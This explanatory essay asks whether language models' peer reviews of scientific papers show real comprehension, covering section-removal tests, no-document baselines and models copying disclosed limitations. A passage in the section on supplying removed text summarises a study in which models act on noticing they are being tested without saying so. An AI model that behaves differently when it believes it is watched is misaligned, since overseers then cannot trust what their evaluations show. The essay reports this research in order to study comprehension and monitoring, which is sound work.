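# Language Models' Reviews of Scientific Papers as a Test of Comprehension

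## What a good review is evidence of

A generated review is a peer review that a language model writes after receiving a scientific paper as input. The paper's text goes into the model's context window, which is the text (instructions, documents, the conversation so far) that the model can process at one time. If the review is good, many readers conclude that the model understood the paper. Judging whether that conclusion follows is harder than judging the quality of the review.

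Journals and conferences use peer review to decide what to publish. They send a submitted paper to specialists, and each specialist returns a report that usually contains a summary of the paper's claims, its strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors and a recommendation or score. Writing such a report looks like a demanding test of comprehension because, in principle, only the summary can come straight from the paper. To object that a control group is missing, or that the conclusion outruns the data, a reviewer has to work out how the argument hangs together and then notice what it lacks. (Many papers also list their own limitations, which makes the test easier than it looks.)

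In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, including reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. One expert complained that a review by Claude 4.5 dwelt on safety when the paper was mainly about MRI methodology. Anyone who treats a review as a sign of comprehension is using reviewing as a probe, a task given to a model to infer something about it that can't be observed directly. Other probes include asking the model to summarise the paper as a rap or to answer a question about it that nobody has asked before.

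### A working definition of comprehension

Comprehension here means that the model's output depends on what the document claims and the reasons it gives, and changes correctly when either changes. Praise for "thorough experiments" would fit many papers, so a review that offers only this does not depend on what a particular paper claims. A review that restates the paper's main conclusion depends on the paper's claims, but if it would read the same with the experiment behind that conclusion deleted, it does not depend on the paper's reasons.

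The definition is close to an idea of the philosopher James Woodward, which *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) includes in its survey of accounts of understanding. For Woodward, grasping a system means being able to answer "What if things had been different?" questions about it, that is, to anticipate which changes in one part would alter the others and which would not. For a paper, such a question might be how much of the conclusion would still hold if the untreated group had also improved.

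Chen and colleagues also use an invented example to show why a score alone is not enough to judge comprehension. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP retrieves its answers from a stored table of observations and gets 83% right on a test. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air friction, and gets 76%. LOOK-UP scores higher even though it contains no representation of how distance depends on time. Under the working definition, EQUATION still shows more comprehension. To make predictions for the Moon, where g is about a sixth of its value on Earth, EQUATION would need only a new value for g, whereas LOOK-UP would need a new table of observations.

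The definition deliberately leaves out consciousness. Masley (2026) does the same in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, where he argues that human understanding mostly does not depend on conscious experience and makes no claim that models have any. The definition is also deliberately limited to one system and one target. Chen and colleagues recommend putting every question about understanding in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a particular system and T a particular thing. Here S is a trained model with a document in its context window and T is that document, so a model may comprehend one paper but not the next.

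### Three views of what would settle the question

Readers of the same review disagree about what it is evidence of, partly because they disagree about what understanding is. Three positions recur, called here the "performance view", the "pattern view" and the "control view".

On the performance view, understanding is good performance on new tasks. A teacher checks whether a student understood a chapter by asking questions the student has not seen, and on this view, if the answers keep coming out right, there is nothing further to find out. Four researchers at the University of California San Diego, including the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, took a similar but weaker position in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than as what constitutes it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces a passage in which they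 say of intelligence in other humans that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and they ask for the same standard for machines. According to the university's account, by Erika Johnson, they grade the evidence in tiers (ordinary conversation, expert problem-solving, revolutionary discovery) and hold that leading models have reached the first two.

Good results support this view. In *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024) tested GPT-4 in March 2024 on eleven short stories from the Discourse Comprehension Test, a clinical test whose stories are kept out of public view. Half of the 88 questions were about what the stories state and half about what a reader has to infer. GPT-4 scored 97%, compared with 93% for 40 adults without brain damage, a difference well within chance. It gave no wrong answers but refused to commit on six questions,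 which the researchers counted as half right. When the researchers asked for summaries, GPT-4 drew hardly any inferences until they told it to include unstated main ideas, and then it drew 54. A summary with few inferences is therefore poor evidence that a model failed to understand the text.

By November 2026 the tasks had become much harder. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Aaronson (2026) announced the news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocking the pattern view's best-known slogan in the title.

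On the pattern view, fluent text shows only learned patterns. A system that has processed enormous amounts of human writing has learned which words go together, including the words experts use in reviews, so it should produce expert-sounding prose whether or not it grasps the subject. Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, collects several early statements of this position to answer them. One comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a passage on GPT-3 and its successors that Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* quotes at greater length. Marcus grants that each model was more likely than the last to answer correctly. He attributes the gain mainly to more data about word sequences, and sees no reason to think the models had acquired "cognitive models of the world"; they "still don't convey genuine comprehension", and so remain easy to break. The linguist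 Emily Bender, who helped popularise the phrase "stochastic parrots", says the meaning comes from the human reader, who makes sense of text that the machine has merely stitched together.

Both still hold the core of this view. Bender repeated in 2026 that people who meet coherent text automatically assume a mind behind it, according to *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report on interviews in the magazine *Undark*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun put it more bluntly in April, when he told an audience at Brown University that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and disputes only what people infer from it. Alpöge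 guided the work for months, and it relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics, which has no equivalent in a field like medicine. The complaint is now that models' successes may not carry over to other fields, rather than that models break easily.

That complaint is directly relevant to reviews. Nobody could have copied the proof, since none existed, and Lean checks a proof's logic regardless of how well it is phrased. There is no such checker for a review of an immunology paper.

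Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the pattern view a mathematical form. Training selects a model f that keeps the average error on n examples low:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how wrong the output f(xᵢ) is when the right answer is yᵢ. This average predicts the error on future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. For a paper unlike anything in the training data, a low average guarantees nothing. That much is correct, but it is weaker than what the same two philosophers wrote in 2021, in a passage that Grunewald quotes: given data from outside its training distribution, "the model will fail".

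Grunewald thinks that was false when they wrote it. His clearest evidence is an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network on addition that wraps round to zero at 113. For a long time the network was right on the sums it had trained on and wrong on all others, as if it had memorised a table. Then its error on new sums fell almost to zero. The researchers looked inside the network and found a general algorithm that turns addition into rotation about a circle. The experiment refutes the idea that such networks can only memorise. It is weaker evidence against Landgrebe and Smith, because the new sums were of the same kind as the old ones. More recently, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all content words in texts with nonsense. They found that models could often recover the sense, for example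 turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". If pattern matching can do that, saying that models only match patterns is a weaker dismissal than it sounds.

There is real evidence on both sides. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review studies in which models solve tasks that researchers once thought required humanlike cognition, along with studies of revealing failures. More studies of either kind will not settle whether models understand. The control view therefore holds that only controlled changes to the input, or evidence from inside the model, can settle it, because the competing explanations make different predictions only about these.

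The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that science lacks adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and she takes animal psychology as her model. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a summary of her NeurIPS 2025 lecture, she retells the case of Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that the horse failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or the horse could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst had to change the test conditions to discover that the horse was reading faces, since more correct answers under the original conditions would never have revealed it.

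Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran a similar test on GPT models that had matched people on letter puzzles (if abc becomes abd, what does pqrs become?). They changed the puzzles to use a made-up alphabet, with some letters reordered or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. In another study, Mitchell's group asked three later reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule behind each visual puzzle they solved. When their solution was right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

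Evidence from inside a model can be stronger still. Grunewald describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, altered that representation, and saw the predicted moves change to match. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings like this make the view that models merely imitate "increasingly untenable", though they add that models, unlike people, run many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. Such findings are also easy to over-read. Grunewald was at first convinced by an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome inside a language model, until he learned that the edited model did not seem to identify the famous tower in Rome as the Eiffel Tower. Few readers of a generated review can inspect the model that wrote it, but they can change the paper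 given to it.

The working definition takes its method from the control view, but people who hold either of the other views can accept it too. Someone who believes in performance can treat an altered paper as another new task, and a sceptic can use it to try to break the model. Marcus said, in the passage Grunewald quotes, that this was still very easy to do.

### Rival explanations of a good review

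Four other explanations can account for an impressive review without comprehension.

- Copying: the model repeats or paraphrases the paper's own statements, including its stated limitations, as if they were its own analysis.
- Memorised style: the model reproduces forms and stock remarks from its training, such as a call for more baselines or a larger sample, that fit many papers.
- Prior knowledge: the model learned about the paper or its topic in training, perhaps including published criticism, and could have written much the same review without the document.
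- Lenient or self-interested grading: the review is worse than its grade, because the grader rewards length and an expert tone, or because the grader is the same model or a close relative of it.

Copying is hard to spot when a program rephrases its source. The writer Ted Chiang, whom Grunewald also quotes, observed that a student who rephrases a text seems to have understood it, while a student who recites it does not. A program that always rephrases may therefore seem to understand more than it does. Prior knowledge can also be mistaken for comprehension, as a commenter under Grunewald's post shows. ChatGPT could solve the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, but explanations of it are all over the internet. The commenter changed the puzzle by making the doors transparent, so that the contestant can see the prize. ChatGPT acknowledged the change but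 still got the answer wrong.

### Weighing a review as evidence

In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against the San Diego group that how an output was produced affects what it is evidence of. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that something is a piece of fruit. It would no longer be enough if many people had been making fake fruit, because even though the object itself would be the same, things that are not fruit would look like that more often.

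Probability theory makes this exact. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief, has a convenient form in odds:

odds of comprehension after the output = odds before × P(output | understood) / P(output | not understood)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a model that understood the paper would produce this output, divided by the probability that a model that did not understand it would. If the ratio is 1, the output is no evidence either way, however brilliant it looks.

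Suppose a reader starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the model understood. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Output | P(output \| understood) | P(output \| not understood) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of comprehension afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible review | 0.95 | 0.80 | about 1.19 | about 54% |
| A review that names a hidden flaw | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | about 92% |
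| A review that misses the hidden flaw | 0.40 | 0.95 | about 0.42 | about 30% |

A plausible review is weak evidence that a model understood the paper. A model that understood will nearly always write one, which is why people find such reviews convincing, but a model that did not understand usually will too. In this example, a plausible review should raise the reader's probability that the model understood only from 50% to 54%. Naming the paper's flaw is far better evidence, because a model that did not understand would hardly ever find it. Missing the flaw is evidence against comprehension, but it counts less heavily than finding it counts in favour, since even a model that understood misses it four times in ten.

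The result depends mostly on how likely a model without comprehension is to name the flaw, and the rival explanations raise that likelihood. If critics have already described the flaw online, such a model might name it 40% of the time instead of 5%. The ratio then drops from 12 to 1.5 and the chance of comprehension from 92% to 60%, even though the sentence in the review is the same. Both also drop if reviewers allege the same flaw against half the papers in the field.

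Collecting more plausible reviews from a model adds next to nothing to the evidence from the first, because a model that can produce one review from memorised style can produce ten. If ten reviews were independent evidence, each would multiply the odds by 1.19, and together they would bring the chance of comprehension to about 85%.

People can use this calculation without agreeing on a starting point. A sceptic who starts at 10% ends at about 12% after the plausible review and 57% after the named flaw; an enthusiast who starts at 90% ends at about 91% and 99%. They still disagree about whether the model understood the paper, but if they accept the same two probabilities, they agree on how strong the evidence is. The formula simplifies by treating comprehension as all or nothing, whereas Chen and colleagues note that understanding comes in degrees. So "understood" has to refer to some particular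 part of the paper, such as the link between one experiment and one conclusion.

Often the reader sees only a review's grade, and then has to compare how probable that grade is if the model understood the paper with how probable it is if the model did not. If a grader passes 99% of reviews from models that understood and 97% of reviews from models that did not, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.02, which barely changes even odds.

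## Removing sections of the paper

Section removal means deleting parts of a paper before giving it to the model, to see which parts the model's output depends on. Suppose a paper claims in its abstract that a drug lowers blood pressure, while its results show the effect in only one of four hospitals. A reviewer who followed the reasoning would object, but would need the results section to do so. If a model writes the same review with and without that section, the review did not depend on the results.

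Researchers can also reverse the test by asking the model to write the missing section. If the model writes a deleted discussion section from the experiments alone, it cannot have copied that section from its input. It may have worked out what the experiments mean, but the paper may also have been in its training data, or the model may have found the answer elsewhere in the remaining text.

### Reviewing what is left

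The best-known experiment of the first kind appears in *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, December 2024), which tested three automated reviewing systems, all running on GPT-4o, with submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. The first test used an empty paper. Two of the systems, AgentReview and the reviewing component of AI Scientist, detected that it was empty and gave it the lowest score, 1. The third, LLM Review, wrote a fluent review that praised "a novel methodology" and robust experiments but warned that the experiments might not cover enough benchmarks. The review was entirely memorised style, since the paper contained no experiments. However, the instructions encouraged this by asking for "potential reasons" to accept and to reject, which exist for any paper.

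The researchers then put the content back in stages. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 10.

| What the system received | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

Including everything after the introduction, which in most papers means the method, experiments and results, raised the average rating by 0.23 points for LLM Review, 0.06 for AgentReview and 0.05 for AI Scientist. Even the two systems that had recognised an empty paper rated a title alone not far below the full text. On average across the systems, title-only papers scored at least as high as 42% of full papers. Three open models of the time gave similar results. When the text was cut off after the introduction, each gave over 95% of its full-paper rating, and Llama-3.1-70B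 rated the shortened papers higher than the complete ones.

Ye and colleagues went further and called the difference in results between a title alone and a whole paper statistically insignificant, because the confidence intervals overlapped. That reason is weak, since two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap. Comparing each paper with its own shortened version would have been a more sensitive test. The finding about the body of the paper does not depend on this claim, because the last two rows are nearly the same.

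The average score could stay the same without the experiments because the model ignores them. It could also stay the same because abstracts already reveal a lot about a paper's quality, so the rest of the text rarely changes the assessment, or because good experiments raise some scores as much as bad ones lower others. One way to distinguish these explanations is to check whether the model's ranking of papers agrees better with human judgement when it sees the whole text.

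Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment in its original form with the leading models of late 2026, but two 2026 studies made roughly the same comparison. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), a model compared 100 papers in pairs, seeing either the full PDF or only the abstract. Depending on the setup, the correlation with human judgement ranged from about 0.40 to 0.70 with full papers and from about 0.30 to 0.66 with abstracts. The full text raised the correlation in every setup, by 0.04 to 0.10.

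The other study concerns a model that its makers had trained to rate papers in line with their long-term impact. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.776 on 1,000 papers that one venue had rejected and another later published. When the researchers deleted the body and left only title and abstract, the correlation fell to 0.741. (The "full" input was itself a truncated paper, so the true gap may be larger.)

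So the body of a paper adds something, but a model can reach most of its agreement with human reviewers without it. This is useful to a conference that wants a cheap first sort of submissions. But it also means that agreement is weak evidence that a model followed the paper's argument, because a model that had read only the abstract would agree almost as well.

Scores are also an insensitive measure because some models give nearly every paper the same mark. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for manuscripts that clearly deserved rejection, 5.4 for borderline ones and 6.8 for those that clearly deserved acceptance. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, read the text alone and gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. A model that gives a 7 to a paper that deserves rejection is unlikely to lower a good paper's score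 when its experiments are deleted. The study also tested the reverse of removal by adding the figures. Qwen's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points in every group, including the weak manuscripts, which looks more like a bonus for having figures than a judgement of their content.

Bunched scores can still carry some information. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated papers from their abstracts and put 97% of them between 6 and 8, yet its ratings correlated with the human scores at 0.42. The small differences between its ratings were therefore not random, and an experimenter who checks only whether the average changes would miss them.

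A review's text can change even when its score does not, so Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared answers in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* Their system, also running on GPT-4o, stored five conference papers and searched them for relevant passages before answering each question. They entered one of the papers, *Anonymity on Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Computing*, in several versions: with only its title, with the abstract, with the abstract and introduction, with the conclusion, and in full. One question was whether this paper had a strong research background and addressed an important question. Given only the title, the system answered that it seemed to, but described a method for recognising nested names in Chinese text, which was the subject of another of the five papers.

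Once the system had the abstract, its answer was about the right paper, and it barely changed when the system also had the introduction or the full text. The researchers found the same points in all three answers and concluded that the system leaned on the abstract and lacked independent judgement. The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. The system was asked whether the paper addressed an important question, which an abstract is meant to explain, so a careful human might also have answered from it. The system also read only the passages that its search found, and a search on the paper's title and the word "background" tends to find the abstract. A question about whether the experiments support the conclusion would have been a much better test.

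The title-only answer is more striking, but the instructions are partly responsible for it. The researchers complain that the model made up an answer rather than admit it lacked information, but their own prompt told it to answer every question and not to fall back on "I don't know". Still, the prompt did not require an answer about a different paper. A model that connected the title to the text it had found would have seen that decentralised computing and Chinese names are unrelated subjects.

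Other evidence, however, suggests that models do use the full text when they have it. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), ChatGPT wrote reports on published work from either the abstract or the whole paper. When it had only the abstract, it sometimes named limitations that the full paper did not have, a mistake it did not make when it had the whole paper. The body of the paper evidently kept it from raising problems that were already addressed there. An average score would not reveal this dependence on the text. Deleting the limitations section would be a useful companion test. Ye and colleagues also found that generated reviews tend to repeat the limitations authors disclose, so a review might lose much of its criticism without that section.

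Some deletions should barely change a review, which makes them useful for comparison. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *MMReview*, deleted the reference lists and tested one model, DeepSeek-V3. The average difference between its soundness scores and the human ones, on a scale of 1 to 4, rose slightly from 0.47 to 0.53. When it had to pick the better of two papers, it was right 66% of the time without the references and 57% with them. The first result rests on 32 papers and the second on 96 comparisons, so both changes may be due to chance. They still give a sense of how much the output changes when a reader would say that nothing important was removed. If deleting the experiments changes the output no more than this, the experiments had no more effect on the review than the reference list did.

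The choice of papers matters too, because removing the body of a paper shows little about the reviewer if the abstract already covers everything important. To build their test set, Gao and colleagues had a model summarise each paper twice, once from the abstract and once from the full text, and favoured papers whose two summaries differed most. A reviewer who reads only the abstract of such a paper misses a lot.

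### Why a model may not mention a gap

There are several reasons why a model might review a paper without mentioning that its results are missing, and not understanding the paper is only one of them. That explanation seems natural because a human who received such a paper would write to the editor.

Most automated reviewers work on text that a program has extracted from a PDF, and these programs lose equations, figures and sometimes whole pages. Authors rarely submit a paper without results, so if the text stops after the introduction, the most likely explanation is often that the rest was lost in extraction. A model that assumes this and reviews the paper charitably may have understood the situation quite well. The review form has fields for strengths, weaknesses and a score, but none for reporting a broken file.

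Noticing that something is missing also seems to be a separate skill. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could detect information that the researchers had deleted from documents. The models did poorly, and did worse when there were fewer deletions. They improved substantially when the researchers put a placeholder where the missing text had been. The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one piece of text to another, has nothing to act on where text is missing. The models tested were from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. An experimenter can easily check for this problem by leaving the heading "Results" in place with a note that the section is missing. If the model now says that it cannot judge the paper's claims, it failed to say so before because it overlooked the gap, and that failure is little evidence about whether it knows what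 results are for.

A model's complaint that something is missing doesn't prove that it noticed a deletion. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 37 of the criticisms that experts examined wrongly described information as missing when the paper provided it, sometimes in another section or the supplementary files. The study attributes these errors to long inputs, because an AI reviewer that ran out of context space condensed what it had read and lost details. A model that makes this complaint about complete papers will sometimes make it about incomplete ones and be right by luck. The complaint is evidence that the model noticed the deletion only if it appears much more often for the shortened paper than for the full one.

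Models can also comment on missing material without any sign of doubt. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gave AI reviewers only the text of papers and found rare cases in which they criticized particular figures. Qwen3-32B, for instance, objected that the examples in two figures were not diverse enough, though it had seen neither. Such criticism is easier to interpret than silence about missing material. A silent reviewer may have assumed that the file was damaged, but that assumption would not justify a confident judgment of a figure the reviewer had not seen.

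A drop in the score after a deletion can also be misleading. Ye et al. and Gao et al. both found that models give longer papers higher scores. A paper that loses its results section also loses several thousand words, so its rating may drop because of length alone. Length could also account for part of the rise in scores from title to whole paper in the 2024 experiment. Replacing the deleted section with irrelevant text of the same length would separate the effect of length from the effect of missing content, but it would make the input even stranger.

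### The no-document baseline

The most extreme removal is to give the model none of the paper. Its result on the same task is then the no-document baseline, which shows how well the model can do from prior knowledge alone.

*Long-Span Question-Answering* (Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration, using novels instead of papers. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated over a thousand questions about Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* and a thousand about *The Wild Huntress*, a little-known novel by Mayne Reid. With the whole book in its context window, the model answered 92.2% of the questions correctly for Hugo and 90.0% for Reid. Without the books, it still answered 87.7% correctly for Hugo but only 27.3% for Reid, so the similar scores with the books don't show that it understood both equally well.

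The accuracy with the book roughly estimates the probability that a model which understood it answers correctly, and the accuracy without the book does the same for a model which did not. With these estimates, the likelihood ratio from the previous section is about 1.05 for a right answer about *Les Misérables*, which raises the probability that the model understood the book from 50% to 51%. For a right answer about *The Wild Huntress*, the ratio is about 3.3, which raises the probability from 50% to 77%.

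A high baseline makes a test uninformative, but it does not show that the model ignored the book. Bohnet and colleagues also compared answers side by side. With all of *Les Misérables* to read, Gemini gave the better answer in 81% of comparisons with its own answers from short retrieved excerpts. Marking answers simply as right or wrong had hidden most of what the text contributed. (Gemini also did the judging, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.)

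Using a document newer than the model's training data is only a partial remedy, because many questions about a new document can be answered without reading it. For *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023), Anthropic had Claude write multiple-choice questions about a US government document published after its training data ended. Some could be answered from general knowledge, such as what the Department of Transportation does. Others were easier to guess because Claude tended to make the right option more detailed than the wrong ones. Claude Instant, a smaller model, chose correctly 34% of the time when given a random section that did not contain the answer, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

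Later researchers have made the baseline a routine part of building a test. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), six frontier models had to answer every question about a collection of documents without seeing any of them, guessing where necessary. Random guessing on yes/no and other two-way questions would get about 3% of all questions right. The models got more than half of these two-way questions right, so they knew some of the answers. Separating luck from knowledge in this way is useful because test builders can reduce lucky answers with harder answer formats, but need less familiar documents to reduce answers from prior knowledge.

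*RECON* (2026) also uses the baseline to filter questions. Three models first tried all 1,604 candidate questions without the document, and the researchers flagged any question that at least two of them got right. The final test has 1,414 questions. Because the filter removed questions these models could answer without the document, their baseline on the remaining questions is bound to be low, so it is no longer independent evidence that the test requires reading.

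For some tasks, a baseline without the text is meaningless. In *SpecRead* (2026), a test on hardware specifications, accuracy on one kind of question fell from 6 out of 10 with the specification to 0 out of 10 without it, which shows that the model needed the text. Accuracy on another kind fell from 9 out of 20 to 0 out of 20, but the researchers drew no conclusion from that drop. Those questions asked the model to find a contradiction planted in the specification, which it could not do without the text, whatever it already knew.

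Peer review is a task of this second kind. A request to review nothing can only produce a refusal or a generic review like the one LLM Review wrote. The baseline needs to identify the paper without supplying its argument. The title-only condition does this, so anything correct in the model's review about the paper's contents comes from the title or from memory. *CGBench* (2025) applies the same idea to research on genetic variants, replacing the full text of a paper with its number in the PubMed database. The researchers suspected that models sometimes judged a variant harmful or benign from memory of its accepted classification rather than from the evidence provided.

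Asking a model what a paper contains, given only the title, is also a quick way to check whether it has seen the paper before. *IdeaScientist* (2026) did this with five models and ten recent papers. None of the 50 responses described the paper as a known work. This rules out the simplest kind of prior knowledge, but *IdeaScientist* notes that a model may still have learned the method or a paraphrase of the paper without connecting either to the title.

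### Supplying what was removed

In 2026 a reader of AI papers, annoyed by takeaways that a model had obviously written, said that one could just as well ask Claude to interpret the experiments. Someone else asked whether the reader had tried this, and predicted that most papers would contain the authors' own guidance on interpretation. The reader then had Claude delete the introduction and discussion from the paper that had prompted the complaint, gave the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, and asked for the key takeaways, written as they would be for a discussion section. The model produced the same five takeaways as the original paper.

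The paper was about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The experimenters tried to strengthen or weaken this recognition by steering, which means altering the model's internal activity while it runs. Opus cited figures from the experiments, for instance that steering a model towards deference raised its rate of harmful failures to act from 1.9% to 13%, and drew conclusions about monitoring AI systems.

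Opus explained the significance of the results, which is much of what a discussion section is for, without seeing the original discussion. This is impressive on its face, but we should consider three other explanations before counting it as comprehension.

One possibility is that the rest of the paper gave the answer away. Authors also put their interpretation in section headings, figure captions and the order in which they report results, as the reader who ran the test admitted. The abstract may have stayed in too, since the account of the test mentions deleting only the introduction and discussion. The details match *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, and if that was the paper, its abstract contains a good part of the answer.

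| Takeaway in both discussions | In the abstract? |
|---|---|
| A model can act on its awareness of a test without voicing it | Yes, in almost the same words |
| Acting on the awareness and voicing it affect each other, although they look independent inside the model | Partly: voicing it reinforces the behaviour |
| Steering works only with the right choice of contrasting examples | Partly: one of four borrowed strategies worked |
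| Whether a model acts alone or asks permission is a separate safety question | No |
| A realistic scenario is not the same as one that hides the test | Yes |

Copying from the abstract could therefore fully explain two of the five takeaways and partly explain two more. It cannot explain the fourth, for which Opus needed the experiments or what the authors said when reporting them.

The second possible explanation for the match is that a model also wrote the original discussion. The reader suspected this from the start and chose the paper for that reason. If Opus or a closely related model had written the original from the same experiments, a match would mainly show that similar models respond alike to similar input. The study of departmental reviews mentioned above found minimal variation among model-written reports, whether they came from the same model or different ones, while human reports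 varied more.

The wording of the two discussions favours these two readings. Both discussions have the heading "Realism is not awareness". A second author who understood the experiments would reach the same point, but could put it in dozens of ways and would hardly ever choose the same four words. Either the phrase, or something near it, was still in the text that Opus received, or the two discussions came from writers with the same habits. The close match makes the result look striking, but it also counts partly against treating the result as evidence of comprehension.

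The third problem is that the test used only one paper. The reader hoped that it was an extreme case and doubted that the discussions of most other papers could be recovered in this way. A prediction about most papers, either way, needs a sample of papers that weren't chosen for their suspicious prose. It would also have been easy to run the test without the document, by giving Opus only the title, asking for five takeaways, and counting how many matched.

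Opus may have understood the experiments, but its pass is weak evidence that it did, because a model that only rearranged the remaining text would also have had a fair chance of passing. A stronger test would use a set of unexpected results, so that a model couldn't get the right takeaway from the abstract or from what the field usually finds.

Many biomedical abstracts have labelled parts such as background, methods, results and conclusion, which makes the same task tidier. *MedConclusion* (2026) gives models such an abstract without its conclusion and asks them to write the most plausible one, using only the information given. The deleted part is short and in a fixed place, so it is clear what the model saw. However, the prompt reveals how many sentences and words the conclusion should have. The stated aim of the research will also often suggest a conclusion before the model reaches the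 results, since trials of new treatments tend to conclude that the treatment helps. Trials where the treatment did not help are therefore a better test of comprehension.

Models did far worse when researchers removed the methods instead. *FrontierScience Bench* (Li, Torres-Garcia et al., 2025) deleted the methods and results from 88 AI papers published in 2024. The researchers also removed figures and reference lists, then went through the remaining text twice by hand to remove hints about the method. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had to reconstruct the method, first as an outline and then as a finished section. A panel of AI judges scored the reconstructions against the originals from 1 to 10, with no model judging its own work. All four models averaged between 3 and 3.5. They tended to get the broad steps right but miss the specifics.

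Several differences could explain the large contrast with the takeaways test. Opus 4.8 is a much newer model, and the earlier study cleaned its papers far more thoroughly. Even a reference list can reveal what a paper says. In *Reconstruction* (2026), models sometimes recovered a paper's central idea from its bibliography alone, including for papers that appeared after the models' training data ended.

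The main difference, though, is the task. A paper's results limit what can sensibly go in its discussion, but competent teams might choose many different methods to answer the same research question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring penalises a method that differs from the published one, even if it would have worked as well or better. A model could therefore understand everything in the redacted paper and still get a 3. The study has no scores from human specialists attempting the same reconstruction, so we can't tell whether a 3 is poor.

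There is little evidence that the grades are reliable. The researchers checked the AI judges against one human on ten reconstructions, and their grades differed by an average of 0.625 points. That is close, but three of the ten differed by a full point or more, which is a lot when the models' averages all lie within half a point of each other. Low grades show that these models could not guess what particular authors had done, but not whether the models understood what the authors wanted to find out. Asking whether the proposed method would answer the paper's question would test that understanding more directly.

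## Reviews that repeat the paper or would fit any paper

A model with the whole paper in its context window can still fill a review without analysing anything. It can restate the paper's own analysis, or it can write memorised stock remarks that would suit hundreds of other papers. A check for one fault tends to miss the other. Comparing a review with its paper exposes copying, but stock remarks look original because the paper contains nothing like them. To catch those remarks, one can compare the review with other papers, but a copied review passes that check because no other paper has quite the same weaknesses.

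Consider again the drug trial that found lower blood pressure in only one of four hospitals. Suppose its authors admit that they followed patients for only six weeks and recruited in a single country. A review might contain these four remarks:

| Review item | In the paper already? | Fits many papers? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up lasted only six weeks. | Yes | No |
| A larger sample would strengthen the findings. | No | Yes |
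| The results may not carry over to other countries. | Yes | Yes |
| The abstract claims a general effect, but three of the four hospitals showed none. | No | No |

Copying or memorised style could explain every remark except the last. The last remark may still be wrong, so someone has to check it against the results.

### Repeating the limitations that authors disclose

Ye and colleagues took 500 papers whose authors had disclosed limitations and measured how much human and generated reviews repeated those limitations. GPT-4o listed the separate criticisms in each text, then paired those that raised the same concern and rated the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10. Pairs rated below 7 did not count. The consistency of two texts is the number of matched criticisms divided by the total number in one of them. Generated reviews were 4.5 times as consistent with the disclosed limitations as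 human reviews. GPT-4o wrote the main set of generated reviews, but three open models also repeated the limitations more than human reviewers did.

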